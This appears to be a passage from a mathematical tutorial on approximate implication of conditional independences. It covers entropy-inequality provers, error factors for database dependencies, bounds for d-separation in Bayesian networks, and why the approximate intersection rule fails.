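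Conclusions about a single variable can need large factors too. Each edge of the cone has a set of elemental terms that are all zero only on that edge. If we take these as premises and add that A is constant, every other variable must be constant. On the edge, the only error is H(A), so the conclusion that B is constant needs a factor of at least H(B)/H(A). Csirmaz gives the largest such ratio as 2 for four variables, 4 for five and at least 9 for six, and conjectures that it grows at least exponentially. For six variables, the bounds on the factor are now 9 and about 10¹⁹. But some edges don't come from any distribution, so actual distributions may need smaller factors.

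These are worst cases over all implications, and for a particular implication the linear program gives a much better answer.

### Software

Raymond Yeung and Ying-On Yan wrote the first program of this kind, the Information Theoretic Inequality Prover (ITIP), which runs under MATLAB. The IEEE Information Theory Society's *Software* page lists several successors, including oXitip, which runs online. Another successor, AITIP, writes out proofs and gives hints for constructing a counterexample when there is no proof (Guo, 2024, *Proving Information Inequalities by Gaussian Elimination*). PSITIP, a Python program, can also prove that a variable with certain properties exists (Li, 2021, *An Automated Theorem Proving Framework for Information-Theoretic Results*). It proved 32 of the 56 theorems in the first 14 chapters of a textbook on network information theory.

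Most of these programs check an inequality whose coefficients are already fixed. The user can either try different coefficients or find λ directly by giving the linear program above to a general solver.

The size of the linear program limits all of these provers. There are 11,530 elemental inequalities for 10 variables and 860,175 for 15. *Revisiting the Stability of the Ingleton Inequality* (Csirmaz, 2026) reports that existing provers work smoothly up to 14 variables. But the practical limit depends on the problem and the time available. *Automated Proving of Shannon-Type Entropy Inequalities via Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Wong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested PSITIP on 60 problems, ten for each number of variables from 10 to 15, with 300 seconds for each problem. PSITIP solved all 20 problems with 10 or 11 variables and none of the others. On a separate set, whose side conditions were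 all equalities, AITIP solved every problem with up to 12 variables and eight of the ten with 13, but only one of the 20 with 14 or 15.

Wong and colleagues also trained a small language model, with 0.6 billion parameters, to build proofs one term at a time. The model starts with the expression it must prove non-negative and proposes a non-negative term to subtract, such as I(A;B|C) or a multiple of a premise. A checker verifies each step, and the proof is complete when nothing is left. The search follows several partial proofs at once and keeps those whose remaining negative coefficients have the smallest total absolute value. In effect, it searches for a solution to the dual program without loading the full list of inequalities.

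The model proved 51 of the 60 problems (85%), including 41 of the 50 with more than 10 variables. Two general-purpose models were simply asked for a proof, and GPT-5.5 managed one and Claude Sonnet 4.6 none, though newer models have since overtaken both. However, the team made the problems with 11 to 15 variables by relabelling ones with 10, so the larger problems may not need harder proofs. On 30 problems with 8 to 10 variables that the team had picked for their difficulty, the best search settings gave 16 proofs. The method is useful when a problem is too large for a solver, but it doesn't look for the smallest factor, and a failed search is not evidence for or against the inequality.

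### When the program fails

If an implication fails for some polymatroid, no factor works, so the dual program is infeasible and the original program has no maximum. The solver can then produce a vector for which every premise is zero and the conclusion is positive. For the intersection rule, one such vector is the entropy vector of the counterexample with three copies of a coin toss.

With four or more variables, the vector may not come from any distribution. Suppose A, B, C and D each have entropy 2, the pair AB has entropy 4, every other pair has 3, and every larger set has 4. These numbers satisfy all of Shannon's inequalities. They make A ⟂ B, C ⟂ D | A, C ⟂ D | B, A ⟂ C | D and A ⟂ D | C exact, but C and D share one bit. The program therefore finds no factor for the implication from these five statements to C ⟂ D. Yet the implication is true, and it even relaxes with a factor of 2,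 by Zhang and Yeung's inequality:

```
I(C;D) ≤ I(A;B) + 2·I(C;D|A) + I(C;D|B) + I(A;C|D) + I(A;D|C)
```

An infeasible program thus shows only that Shannon's inequalities are not enough to prove the implication. The next step is to look for a distribution with the entropies that the solver found, since such a distribution would refute the implication. If there seems to be none, one can add known inequalities beyond Shannon's, some of which PSITIP can derive automatically, to the constraints and run the program again. This may still not give an answer, because no algorithm can decide every implication between independence statements.

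## How the error grows with the number of variables

The linear program of the previous section has one unknown for every set of variables, so it is impractical for a table of 100 columns, and the general guarantee's factor of (2ⁿ)! is too large to be useful. But three kinds of premise have much smaller factors that depend only on the size of the conclusion. They are saturated statements (which mention every variable in the system), functional dependencies, and marginal statements (which have no condition, such as A ⟂ BC). Saturated statements and functional dependencies come from database design.

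### Dependencies in a table

This table lists which teachers and books go with which courses:

```
course     room   teacher   book
algebra    12     Ann       Artin
algebra    12     Ann       Lang
algebra    12     Bob       Artin
algebra    12     Bob       Lang
logic      7      Carol     Boolos
logic      7      Carol     Enderton
```

The course determines the room, which is a functional dependency. The table also has a multivalued dependency, because every teacher of a course appears with every book for that course. As Suciu explains, a multivalued dependency lets us split the table in two without losing information. Here, one table would list courses with teachers (three rows) and the other courses with rooms and books (four rows). To join them, we combine each row of one with every row of the other that has the same course, which gives back the original six rows.

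Lee's translation from tables to entropies turns the two dependencies into H(room | course) = 0 and I(teacher; room, book | course) = 0. The translation works for multivalued dependencies because the table's rows for each course form a complete grid of teachers against books. If a cell is picked at random from a complete grid, its row and column are independent. If a cell were missing, its probability would be zero even though its row and column both had positive probability, so the row and column would not be independent.

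Deleting the row for algebra, Bob and Lang leaves the two smaller tables unchanged, so joining them brings the row back. In the five-row table, teacher and book share 0.25 bits of information among the algebra rows and 0.15 bits on average. The missing row might be a clerical error, or Bob might really not use Lang's book. A program that mines dependencies from the data can't distinguish these cases, so it has to accept some dependencies that hold only approximately. Functional dependencies have the same problem. If postcodes determine towns in a table of 1,000 rows, and someone misspells the town in one of the ten rows for some postcode, H(town | postcode) rises from 0 to 0.0047 bits.

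### Testing an implication on two rows

Looking for a factor makes sense only if the exact implication is valid. For saturated statements and functional dependencies, this can be checked using only tables with two rows, each with probability 1/2. In such a table, X ⟂ Y | Z fails exactly when the rows agree on all of Z but differ somewhere in X and somewhere in Y, and its error is then one bit. A functional dependency fails when the rows agree on the determining columns but differ in the columns they should determine.

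Suppose we want to know whether the multivalued dependency above implies that teacher and book are independent given course and room. A two-row counterexample would need rows that agree on course and room and differ in both teacher and book. Such rows would also violate the multivalued dependency, so the implication passes the test.

An implication is false if some pair of rows satisfies its premises and violates its conclusion. Kenig and Suciu proved that if the premises are saturated statements or functional dependencies and no such pair exists, the implication holds for every distribution and also relaxes. For dependencies in tables, the exact version of this test dates from 1981. The test depends only on which columns the two rows agree on, so there are 15 cases for four columns and 1,023 for ten. For 100 columns there are about 10³⁰, but the search for a refuting pair is a problem in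 propositional logic, so a satisfiability solver can do it.

For other kinds of premise, an implication can pass the test and still be false. For example, no two-row table refutes the step from X ⟂ Y to X ⟂ Y | Z, but the step fails when X and Y are independent coin tosses and Z records whether they differ.

### One variable against one other

The core theorem of Kenig and Suciu concerns conclusions of the form x ⟂ y | Z, where x and y are single variables and Z is any set of others. If the premises are saturated and the implication passes the two-row test, its factor is 1. Functional dependencies are also allowed as premises, because each splits into two saturated terms with the same total error:

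```
H(Y|X) = I(Y; all other variables | X) + H(Y | all variables except Y)
```

The proof is by induction on the number of variables outside Z.

1. Take two rows that agree on Z and differ everywhere else. They violate the conclusion, so they also violate some premise A ⟂ B | C. This means that C lies inside Z, while A and B each contain a variable outside it. As the premise is saturated, x and y both appear in A or B.
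2. If x and y are on opposite sides, decomposition and weak union turn the premise into the conclusion. The conclusion's error is then at most the error of this one premise.
3. If both are in A, then B contains some other variable u outside Z. Write B₁ for the part of B inside Z and B₂ for whatever is left of B besides u and B₁. The chain rule cuts both the premise and a slightly stronger conclusion in two:

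```
I(A;B|C)  = I(A;uB₁|C) + I(A;B₂|CuB₁)
I(x;y|Z) ≤ I(x;uy|Z)   = I(x;u|Z) + I(x;y|uZ)
```

4. The first part of the premise bounds I(x;u|Z), and the proof doesn't use that part again. The second part is still saturated, so it joins the remaining premises.
5. It remains to bound I(x;y|uZ), which has one variable fewer outside the condition. Any two rows that violate this new conclusion also violate the old one, so they violate some premise. It can't be the part already used, because the rows agree on u and B₁. The remaining premises therefore imply the new conclusion, and by induction its error is at most their sum.

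Eventually x and y are the only variables outside the condition, so there is no u to choose and the proof ends at step 2. The proof has used each part of each premise for at most one term, which gives the factor of 1.

Kenig and Suciu state the theorem more generally, for premises that contain all the conclusion's variables but not necessarily every variable in the system. This version is false. Let U and V be independent fair coin tosses, and let X and Y both record whether U and V differ. Then XY ⟂ U, XY ⟂ V and X ⟂ Y | UV hold exactly, and all three contain X and Y. No pair of rows refutes the implication to X ⟂ Y, yet X and Y share one bit of information. The induction fails at step 5, because a premise that doesn't contain u may not help prove the new conclusion.

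### From one pair to larger groups

By the chain rule, I(A;B|C) is a sum of |A|·|B| terms, each with a single variable on either side, where |A| is the number of variables in A. The premises imply that each term is zero, and each term is at most the premises' sum, so I(A;B|C) is at most |A|·|B| times that sum. If A and B share no variables, their sizes add up to at most n, and the product is largest when each has n/2 variables, which gives the bound of n²/4.

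Kenig later reduced the factor to the smaller of |A| and |B|, which is at most n/2. The improvement comes from proving that a single variable a has factor 1 against a whole group B. The induction is similar, and again starts from a premise that the two rows violate. If part of B is on the opposite side of this premise from a, the chain rule separates that part, and a piece of the premise pays for it. If all of B is on the same side as a, let Y be the variables on the other side that are not yet in the condition C. Then

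```
I(a;B|C) ≤ I(aY;B|C) = I(Y;B|C) + I(a;B|YC)
```

One premise bounds the first term, and by induction the other premises bound the second. Splitting the smaller side of the conclusion into single variables then gives the factor.

```
number of variables       4       10       100
n²/4                      4       25     2,500
n/2                       2        5        50
```

If the premises' errors sum to 0.01 bits, a conclusion that sets five variables against five others has an error of at most 0.25 bits by the older bound and 0.05 bits by Kenig's newer one. With 50 variables against 50, the bounds are 25 bits and 0.5 bits. Fifty yes-or-no variables can share at most 50 bits with anything, so a bound of 25 bits is nearly useless. Even splits like these give the largest bounds for a given number of variables. For one variable against 99 others, Kenig's bound equals the premises' total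 error, while the older bound is 99 times that.

### Conclusions that are functional dependencies

When the conclusion is a functional dependency, the factor is 1 if only a single variable is determined, as Kenig proved, or if all the premises are also functional dependencies, because deriving the conclusion uses each premise at most once. Kenig and Suciu also state that the factor is 1 whenever the conclusion is a functional dependency, and Suciu's survey repeats this, but it is not true in general, since their proof relies on the false version of the core theorem.

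For a counterexample, let A, B and C be independent fair coin tosses and let D be their parity. Take these premises:

```
AB ⟂ CD                                          error 1
AC ⟂ BD                                          error 1
each variable is determined by the other three   error 0
```

When all the premises hold exactly, every variable is constant, because two different rows would violate a functional dependency if they differed in only one column, and at least one of the independences if they differed in more. The premises therefore imply that the empty set determines A, B, C and D, or H(ABCD) = 0. In the example, the premises' errors sum to 2 bits but H(ABCD) is 3 bits, so the factor must be at least 3/2.

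For a functional dependency, the two sides of the conclusion are the same set, so Kenig's bound is the number of variables determined, which is 4 here and can exceed n/2. In practice, one can avoid a large factor by splitting the conclusion into dependencies that each determine one variable and so have factor 1.

### Is the growth real?

The same construction works for any number of variables and shows that no constant factor is enough. The n variables are n − 1 independent fair tosses and their parity, numbered in binary from 0. For each binary digit, one premise is that the variables with a 0 in that place are independent of those with a 1. For each variable, another premise is that the other variables determine it. Any two variables have different numbers, so at least one of the independence premises separates them, and as before the premises force every variable to be constant.

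When the variables are the tosses and their parity, each independence has an error of one bit, and the functional dependencies hold exactly. For 100 variables, seven digits are enough, so the errors of the premises sum to 7 bits, while the joint entropy is 99 bits. The factor must therefore be at least 99/7, or about 14.

The conclusion can be made an ordinary independence by giving each of 50 variables an exact copy and keeping each variable together with its copy in the premises. The premises still force everything to be constant, so they imply that the originals are independent of the copies. Six binary digits are enough to label 50 variables, so the premises now sum to 6 bits, while the originals and copies share 49 bits. For 100 variables, the best factor for conclusions with two separate sides is therefore between about 8 and 50. The same argument puts it between 4/3 and 5 for ten variables,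 and between 1 and 2 for four. The lower bound grows like n divided by its logarithm, so the upper bound of n/2 can't exceed the best factor by much more than a logarithmic factor.

There is another case in which even a large conclusion has factor 1. Call two premises disjoint if no pair of rows can violate both, which happens when one side of one premise lies inside the condition of the other. Kenig and Suciu proved that saturated premises have factor 1 for any saturated independence if every two of them are disjoint. For instance, A ⟂ BD | C and B ⟂ D | AC are disjoint, because A is in the condition of the second statement. They imply AB ⟂ D | C, and the chain rule confirms the factor:

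```
I(AB;D|C) = I(A;D|C) + I(B;D|AC) ≤ I(A;BD|C) + I(B;D|AC)
```

The general proof represents information by areas in a Venn diagram, some of which can be negative. Disjoint premises cover separate regions that together contain the conclusion's region. The areas of each premise's region that lie outside the conclusion's region add up to zero or more, so the conclusion's total can't exceed the sum of the premises' totals.

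### Marginal premises

For marginal premises, Kenig proves the same bound, the smaller of |A| and |B|. Every valid conclusion still follows from the semi-graphoid rules, although the two-row test doesn't work here. Some implications can be rejected quickly. If the premises are all independences between separate groups, at least one of them must mention every variable in the conclusion, including those in its condition. If none does, let all the variables be fair coin tosses that are independent except that those in the conclusion always have an even number of heads. Any set that leaves out one of the conclusion's variables is then fully independent, so every premise holds, but the conclusion fails by one bit. This is why A ⟂ B, A ⟂ C and B ⟂ C don't imply A ⟂ BC.

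The proof of the bound starts by deleting from each premise the variables that don't occur in the conclusion. Kenig shows that the shortened premises still imply the conclusion, and deleting variables never increases an error. A premise about 100 variables therefore gives no worse a bound than one about only the few that occur in the conclusion.

It is less clear whether the factor has to grow for marginal premises. Kenig gives no example in which it exceeds 1. In the earlier two-office example, where all the premises are marginal, the bound gives a factor of 2 for the women's arrival times against the men's, but the best factor is 1.

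### Splitting a table that only nearly splits

A database designer cares less about bits than about spurious rows, which are the rows that appear when someone joins the smaller tables but that were not in the original. Suppose that a table has N rows, and that splitting it into columns XY and XZ and joining the parts again gives J rows. Then

```
I(Y;Z|X) ≤ log₂(J/N)
```

The proof uses the distribution that has the same XY and XZ frequencies as the table but makes Y and Z independent given X. Its entropy is H(XY) + H(XZ) − H(X), which is at most log₂ J because only the J rows of the join have positive probability. This entropy exceeds the original table's entropy, log₂ N, by I(Y;Z|X), so log₂ J ≥ log₂ N + I(Y;Z|X). In the five-row course table, the error of 0.15 bits implies that the join adds at least 11% more rows, and it actually adds 20%.

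*Quantifying the Loss of Acyclic Join Dependencies* (2022) proves this kind of bound for splits into any number of tables, provided that the tables form a tree in which neighbours share the columns on which they join. It measures the error of the whole split by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original table's distribution to the one that the smaller tables induce. For columns X, Y, Z and W split into XY, YZ and ZW, the chain rule gives

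```
error = I(X;ZW|Y) + I(Y;W|Z) ≤ I(X;ZW|Y) + I(XY;W|Z)
```

The two terms on the right are the errors of the multivalued dependencies that justify splitting at Y and at Z. The error of the whole split is at most their sum, so a program can combine mined dependencies into a larger split and add up their errors to get an upper bound on the error of that split.

But the inequality between bits and rows gives only a minimum number of spurious rows, so a small error doesn't guarantee that there are few. Suppose a shop has sold each of 100 products to each of 100 customers, and another 100 customers have each bought one product that nobody else bought. The sales table has 10,100 rows, and the mutual information between customer and product is only 0.15 bits. If the shop keeps only a list of its 200 customers and a list of its 200 products, joining them gives 40,000 rows, almost four times as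 many. In larger tables of this kind, the ratio can grow without limit while the mutual information approaches zero.

*Quantifying the Loss of Acyclic Join Dependencies* derives an upper bound on the number of spurious rows by assuming that the table is random. The bound holds with high probability, and for large tables it approaches the minimum. In such a table, an error of t bits means that the join has about 2ᵗ times as many rows as the original. Suppose the errors of the mined dependencies sum to 0.01 bits. For five columns against five, Kenig's bound is then 0.05 bits, or about 3.5% more rows, while the older bound is 0.25 bits, or 19% more. For 50 columns against 50, Kenig's bound allows 41% more rows, while the older bound allows about 33 million times as many rows as the original.

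Real tables may resemble the shop's table more than a random one, so it is safer to count the rows the join would produce before splitting. For a split into two tables, we can do this without computing the join. For each value of the shared columns, we multiply the number of matching rows in one table by the number in the other, then add up the products. For the courses, this gives 2 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 6 rows.

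## Reading independences off a graph that fits only approximately

For saturated and marginal premises, the best known factor grows with the size of the conclusion, but for premises that come from a directed acyclic graph it does not. Such a graph implies many independences besides the ones in its definition, and a procedure called d-separation finds all of them by following the arrows. If the graph fits a distribution only approximately, each of these independences is off by at most the graph's Bayes-net error, regardless of the number of variables.

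### Chains, forks and colliders

A music teacher gives one student a lesson every week, and the neighbour can hear it. Five yes-or-no variables describe a week:

```
      F           F   whether there is a flu outbreak in town
     ↙ ↘          T   whether the teacher is ill
    T   S         S   whether the student is ill
     ↘ ↙          L   whether the lesson goes ahead
      L           N   whether the neighbour takes a nap
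      ↓
      N
```

A trail is a route from one variable to another that may follow arrows in either direction. Whether a trail carries information depends on the nodes along the way and on what one already knows. There are three cases:

- In a chain, such as T → L → N, the middle node passes information on. The teacher's illness helps to predict the nap, but not for someone who already knows whether the lesson went ahead. Knowing L blocks the trail.
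- In a fork, such as T ← F → S, the middle node is a common cause. If the teacher is ill, an outbreak is more likely, and so is the student's illness. Knowing F blocks the trail.
- In a collider, such as T → L ← S, two arrows meet. Here the trail is blocked to begin with, and knowing L opens it. If the lesson didn't go ahead although the teacher was well, the student was probably ill. Knowing a descendant of the collider also opens the trail, because a nap suggests that there was no lesson.

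A longer trail is blocked if any node on it blocks it. A set of variables C d-separates A from B if it blocks every trail between them. In the example, F d-separates T from S, because F blocks the fork and the collider at L blocks the only other trail. F and L together do not d-separate T from S, because conditioning on L opens the collider. T and S together d-separate F from N, because each trail from F to N is a chain through T or S.

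### The basis and its errors

The graph's recursive basis has one statement for each variable, namely that it is independent of the earlier variables that are not its parents, given its parents. In the order F, T, S, L, N, the statements for F and T are empty. That leaves three:

```
S ⟂ T | F
L ⟂ F | TS
N ⟂ FTS | L
```

As Kenig recounts, Geiger, Verma and Pearl proved around 1990 that d-separation finds exactly the independences that follow from the basis, and that the semi-graphoid rules can derive all of them. For instance, F ⟂ N | TS is not in the basis but follows from the second and third statements.

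None of the three is likely to hold exactly. Suppose there is an outbreak in half of all weeks. The teacher and the student are each ill in 30% of outbreak weeks and 10% of other weeks. They sometimes infect each other, so both are ill in 12% and 2% of these weeks, instead of the 9% and 1% that independence would give. The lesson never goes ahead if either is ill, and in outbreak weeks the teacher also cancels 10% of the lessons for which both are well. The neighbour never naps during a lesson. When there is none, the neighbour naps 90% of the time in normal weeks but only 80% of the time in outbreak weeks, when the neighbour's own children are more often at home. Each of these complications violates one basis statement:

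```
I(S;T|F)      infection between the two         0.0108 bits
I(L;F|TS)     lessons cancelled as a precaution 0.0367
I(N;FTS|L)    the neighbour's children          0.0037
              Bayes-net error                   0.0512
```

### The factor is 1

Because the semi-graphoid rules are enough to derive every d-separation, each one has some finite factor, but counting the uses of each premise could give a large one. Kenig (2021), in *Approximate Implication with d-Separation*, proved that the factor is always 1. If C d-separates A from B, then

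```
I(A;B|C) ≤ Σᵢ I( Xᵢ ; earlier non-parents | parents )
```

for every distribution. If C does not d-separate them, no finite factor works, because some distribution fits the graph exactly and still makes A and B dependent given C. The same test therefore settles both the exact and the approximate question. Undirected graphs have no such guarantee, because reading independences off them relies on the intersection rule.

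In the example, the outbreak should be independent of the nap once we know who is ill (F ⟂ N | TS). The theorem bounds the error in this statement at 0.0512 bits, and the actual error is 0.0327 bits.

Kenig shows that the factor cannot be lower than 1, using the earlier family of implications that includes the coin toss and the 100 envelopes, where the conclusion's error exactly equals the sum of the premises' errors. Those premises are the recursive basis of a graph in which one variable (the coin toss) has no arrows and all the others (the envelopes) are connected to one another.

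### A proof by projection

The theorem has a short proof that doesn't follow any derivation step by step. Let P be the actual distribution, and let Q be the product of P's conditional distributions for each variable given its parents in the graph. In the example, Q describes weeks in which each variable responds to its parents as before, but all other influences are gone. Q is the distribution nearest to P among those that fit the graph, and Friedman and colleagues call it the projection of P. *Approximate Implication with d-Separation* doesn't use Q, but three facts about Q give the theorem.

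1. D(P‖Q), the Bayes-net error, is the sum of the basis errors.

2. Dropping variables cannot raise a divergence. This follows from the chain rule for divergences, which *Positive-rate PCA and IPS with stationary Bernoulli measures are rapidly forgetful* (2026) gives in this form:

```
D(P_XY ‖ Q_XY) = D(P_X ‖ Q_X) + D(P_Y|X ‖ Q_Y|X)
```

The last term is an average over the values of X and is never negative, so dropping Y cannot increase the divergence.

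3. I(A;B|C) is the smallest divergence from P to any distribution in which A is independent of B given C. Ibinson, Linden and Winter (2006), in *Robustness of quantum Markov chains*, prove this by splitting the divergence to any such distribution R into four parts:

```
D(P_ABC ‖ R_ABC) = I(A;B|C) + D(P_C ‖ R_C)
                            + D(P_A|C ‖ R_A|C) + D(P_B|C ‖ R_B|C)
```

   Only the last three depend on R. None of them is negative, and all three vanish when R has the same conditionals as P.

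Now suppose that C d-separates A from B. Because Q fits the graph exactly, A is independent of B given C under Q, so we can take R = Q in the third fact. The first two facts then finish the proof:

```
I(A;B|C) ≤ D(P_ABC ‖ Q_ABC) ≤ D(P ‖ Q) = sum of the basis errors
```

The proof requires only one distribution that satisfies all the premises at once and whose divergence from P is at most the sum of the premises' errors, so it doesn't matter how often a derivation uses each premise. Such a distribution always exists when the premises come from a graph, but it may not exist for an arbitrary list of premises.

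This explains the factor of 2 in the earlier example where A and B were independent coin tosses and C and D both recorded whether they differed. Together its premises require all four variables to be independent, and the nearest distribution of that kind is 2 bits away. A graph without arrows makes the same requirement through a different list:

```
premises                                     errors     sum
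A ⟂ B,  C ⟂ D | AB,  AB ⟂ CD                0, 0, 1     1
A ⟂ B,  C ⟂ AB,      D ⟂ ABC   (the basis)  0, 1, 1     2
```

The two lists are equivalent when they hold exactly, but only the errors of the second add up to the divergence. Getting a factor of 1 therefore requires measuring the errors of the basis itself rather than those of another list that implies the same independences.

Kenig's own proofs use only Shannon's inequalities, so they cover all polymatroids. The linear program for a d-separated conclusion therefore never needs a factor above 1. The original proof uses areas in a Venn diagram, and Kenig later gave a simpler one that removes the last variable in the order and repeats. If the conclusion doesn't mention that variable, we can simply delete it. If the variable is on one side of the conclusion, we first add any of its parents that the conclusion doesn't mention, and then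 split it off with the chain rule. For F ⟂ N | TS, the last variable is N and its missing parent is L:

```
I(F;N|TS) ≤ I(F;LN|TS) = I(F;L|TS) + I(F;N|TSL)
```

The last term is at most N's basis error, by weak union and decomposition. The term before it no longer involves N, so the procedure continues with the smaller graph. Here that term is already the basis error of L. If the last variable is in the conditioning set, a property of d-separation allows moving it to one of the two sides, which gives the previous case.

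### From one graph to another

The projection argument also works when the conclusion is a whole graph. If every distribution that fits graph G also fits graph H, then the Bayes-net error of H is at most that of G, for any distribution P. Wentworth calls this the Bookkeeping Rule. It holds because the product Q along G fits G, and so also fits H. The error of H is the divergence from P to the nearest distribution that fits H, and that distribution can't be further from P than Q is. *On the Interventional Kullback-Leibler Divergence (2023)* notes that the product is also the nearest distribution for continuous variables, with integrals in place of sums.

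The simplest use is to add an arrow, which removes a restriction and so can't raise the error. *Conditions Under Which Conditional Independence and Scoring Methods Lead to Identical Selection* gives the exact reduction, which is the information the new parent carries about the node once the old parents are known. In the example, adding an arrow from F to L reduces the error by 0.0367 bits, from 0.0512 to 0.0145.

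If two graphs permit exactly the same distributions, the rule applies in both directions and their errors are equal. For example, reversing the arrow from F to T changes neither the set of distributions nor the error. But if the arrow from L to N were reversed, N would have no parents, and the graph would require naps to be independent of flu and illness, which the original graph does not imply. The error would rise from 0.05 to 0.57 bits.

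Adding arrows can also tighten the bound on a single independence. Before applying the theorem, we can add any arrows that leave the d-separation intact, and the savings come off the bound. For F ⟂ N | TS, we can add an arrow from T to S, because T and S still block every trail. This removes the error due to infection, which has nothing to do with the conclusion. (Arrows from T and S to N would also be harmless, but they would save almost nothing here.) The same method gives much better bounds for two other conclusions:

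```
conclusion     arrows added                    bound before  bound after  actual error
S ⟂ T | F      F to L;  F, T and S to N           0.0512       0.0108       0.0108
F ⟂ N | L      T to S;  F to L                    0.0512       0.0037       0.0037
F ⟂ N | TS     T to S                             0.0512       0.0404       0.0327
```

Adding an arrow can improve a graph's fit but remove the independence one wants. The arrow from F to L removes most of this graph's error, but it opens the trail F → L → N, so F ⟂ N | TS no longer follows.

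### Small errors at many nodes

The error in a conclusion is at most the sum of the basis errors, so if each of n variables has a basis error of up to ε, the bound is nε. With 100 variables and 0.01 bits each, the bound is a whole bit, and the envelopes show that the error can be that large. To guarantee that every conclusion is within 0.01 bits, the average basis error has to be at most about 0.0001 bits. A program that learns a graph from data by accepting every independence whose error is below a fixed threshold can therefore produce a graph with badly wrong conclusions.

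The relevant n is often much smaller than the number of variables in the graph. A variable without children can be deleted, together with its basis error, if it doesn't appear in the conclusion. Repeating this leaves only the variables in the conclusion and their ancestors, which are the variables with a directed path to them. If a conclusion involves three variables that have four other ancestors in total, its error is at most 7ε, even in a graph with 1,000 variables.

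## Steps that use the intersection rule

Independences read off a directed graph have good bounds because their proofs need only the semi-graphoid rules. Other proofs, including the usual ones about undirected graphs, also need the intersection rule: A ⟂ B | C and A ⟂ C | B together give A ⟂ BC. (If all three statements have a further condition, the same arguments apply to each of its values separately.)

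### Why the exact rule needs positive probabilities

Suppose both premises hold exactly. Then for any values b and c that can occur together,

```
P(a|b) = P(a|b,c) = P(a|c)
```

The premise A ⟂ C | B gives P(a|b,c) = P(a|b), and the premise A ⟂ B | C gives P(a|b,c) = P(a|c). If every value of B can occur with every value of C, then for each a, P(a|b) and P(a|c) have the same value for all b and c. That value must be P(a), so A is independent of the pair (B, C).

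When A, B and C are three copies of one coin toss, the argument fails because B never shows heads while C shows tails. It then gives no reason for P(a | B = heads) to equal P(a | C = tails), and for a = heads, the first is 1 and the second is 0. The argument requires positive probabilities only for the pairs of values of B and C, so zero probabilities that involve A do not affect it.

### Noisy copies of a coin

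When every combination of values has positive probability, the exact intersection rule holds, but the approximate rule can still fail. For example, let A be a fair coin toss, and let B and C be two reports of it, each wrong with probability δ, independently of the other. All eight combinations of values then have positive probability.

For δ = 0.01, the two reports disagree with probability 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0198. Write h(p) for the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. Then

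```
I(A;B|C) = H(B|C) − H(B|AC) = h(0.0198) − h(0.01) = 0.140 − 0.081 = 0.06
I(A;BC)  = I(A;B) + I(A;C|B) = (1 − 0.081) + 0.06 = 0.98
```

By symmetry, I(A;C|B) is also 0.06 bits. Someone who has read one report gains little from the other, because the first is right 99% of the time. But the two reports together almost settle the toss. More accurate reports make the premises more nearly true and the conclusion more nearly as false as it can be:

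```
δ         I(A;B|C)   I(A;C|B)   I(A;BC)   conclusion / sum of premises
0.01       0.060      0.060      0.98         8
0.001      0.0094     0.0094     1.00        53
0.0001     0.0013     0.0013     1.00       393
```

The last column grows without limit, so no single factor works for all positive distributions, as Kenig proved. The core of Kenig's own example resembles the noisy copies. It has three bits that nearly always agree, and each of the six combinations in which they disagree has the same small probability.

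### Missing edges in an undirected graph

An undirected graphical model, or Markov network, has an edge between two variables unless they are independent given all the others. A set of variables separates two groups if every path between the groups passes through the set. In a positive distribution, the groups are then independent given the separating set. The proof derives this from the independences of non-adjacent pairs using the intersection rule, so small errors in those pairwise independences don't bound the error in the independence between the groups.

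For example, if the noisy copies have δ = 0.01, a program that omits an edge whenever the error is below 0.1 bits puts no edges between A, B and C. (The error for B and C is zero because they are exactly independent given A.) In a graph without edges, even the empty set separates A from B and C, so the graph implies that the toss is independent of both reports, although the reports together share 0.98 bits with it.

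The problem doesn't depend on very accurate measurements. Suppose twelve witnesses to a fair coin toss each report the result, and each is independently wrong 10% of the time. Ten reports almost always reveal the result, and the other two are independent given the result. Any two reports therefore share less than 0.003 bits given the other ten. A program with a threshold of 0.01 bits again finds no edges, but each report shares more than half a bit with the other eleven taken together. With more witnesses, any two reports would share even less given the rest.

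A directed graph without arrows also represents complete independence, but its recursive basis includes the statement that the first two reports are unconditionally independent. Those two reports share 0.32 bits of information, so the problem shows up in the basis error.

### A bound when no pair is too rare

The factor is finite if there is a lower limit on the probabilities. Let β be the smallest of all the conditional probabilities P(b|c) and P(c|b). Then

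```
I(A;BC) ≤ 3/(2β) · ( I(A;B|C) + I(A;C|B) )
```

If every pair of values (b,c) has probability at least m, then β is at least m, so 3/(2m) also works as a factor. A is unrestricted. When β = 0.1, the factor is 15, so if each premise has an error of 0.001 bits, the conclusion has an error of at most 0.03 bits.

The bound follows from a theorem in *Quantum Entropy Contraction and Factorization from Hypercontractivity* (Gao and Wang, 2026). The paper proves the theorem for quantum systems, which include ordinary distributions as a special case. The proof of the bound compares the distribution of (B,C) given a value of A with the overall distribution of (B,C). The divergence between the two, averaged over the values of A, is I(A;BC).

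1. Consider an operation that tosses a fair coin and then either redraws B from its distribution given C, or redraws C from its distribution given B. It leaves the overall distribution of (B,C) unchanged.
2. If the operation always reduces the divergence from the overall distribution to at most η times what it was, Gao and Wang's theorem gives the factor 3/(2(1−η)). The idea is that when both premises nearly hold, redrawing either variable changes the distribution given A very little. But an operation that changes a distribution very little can't bring it much closer to the overall one, so the two must already have been close.
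3. It remains to show that η is at most 1 − β. Take two starting pairs (b,c) and (b′,c′) that differ in both values. One redraw can turn either of them into (b,c′) or into (b′,c), each with probability at least β/2, so the two distributions of outcomes overlap by at least β. If the pairs have a value in common, the outcomes overlap by at least 1/2, which is no less than β when B and C each have at least two values. It is a standard result that an operation with this much overlap reduces every divergence to at most 1 − β times its size.

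Step 2 needs some form of triangle inequality, because it compares two redrawn distributions through the original one. The Kullback–Leibler divergence doesn't satisfy one, so Gao and Wang use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, whose square root does. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of two distributions from their midpoint.

The factor has to grow like 1/β. Let B and C be fair bits that disagree with probability β. Let A be a coin that is slightly biased towards heads if both bits are 1, equally biased towards tails if both are 0, and fair if they disagree. As the bias shrinks, the ratio of the conclusion to the premises approaches 1/(2β), so the bound is at most three times the best possible one. The bound is looser for the noisy copies. With δ = 0.01, β is 0.0198 and the factor is 76, although 8.3 would be enough for that distribution.

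For more than two variables, Marton (2015), in *Logarithmic Sobolev inequalities in discrete product spaces*, proved an inequality for divergences. Averaging it over the values of A gives

```
I(A;X₁…Xₙ) ≤ 2/(β(1−s)²) · Σᵢ I(A;Xᵢ | all the other X's)
```

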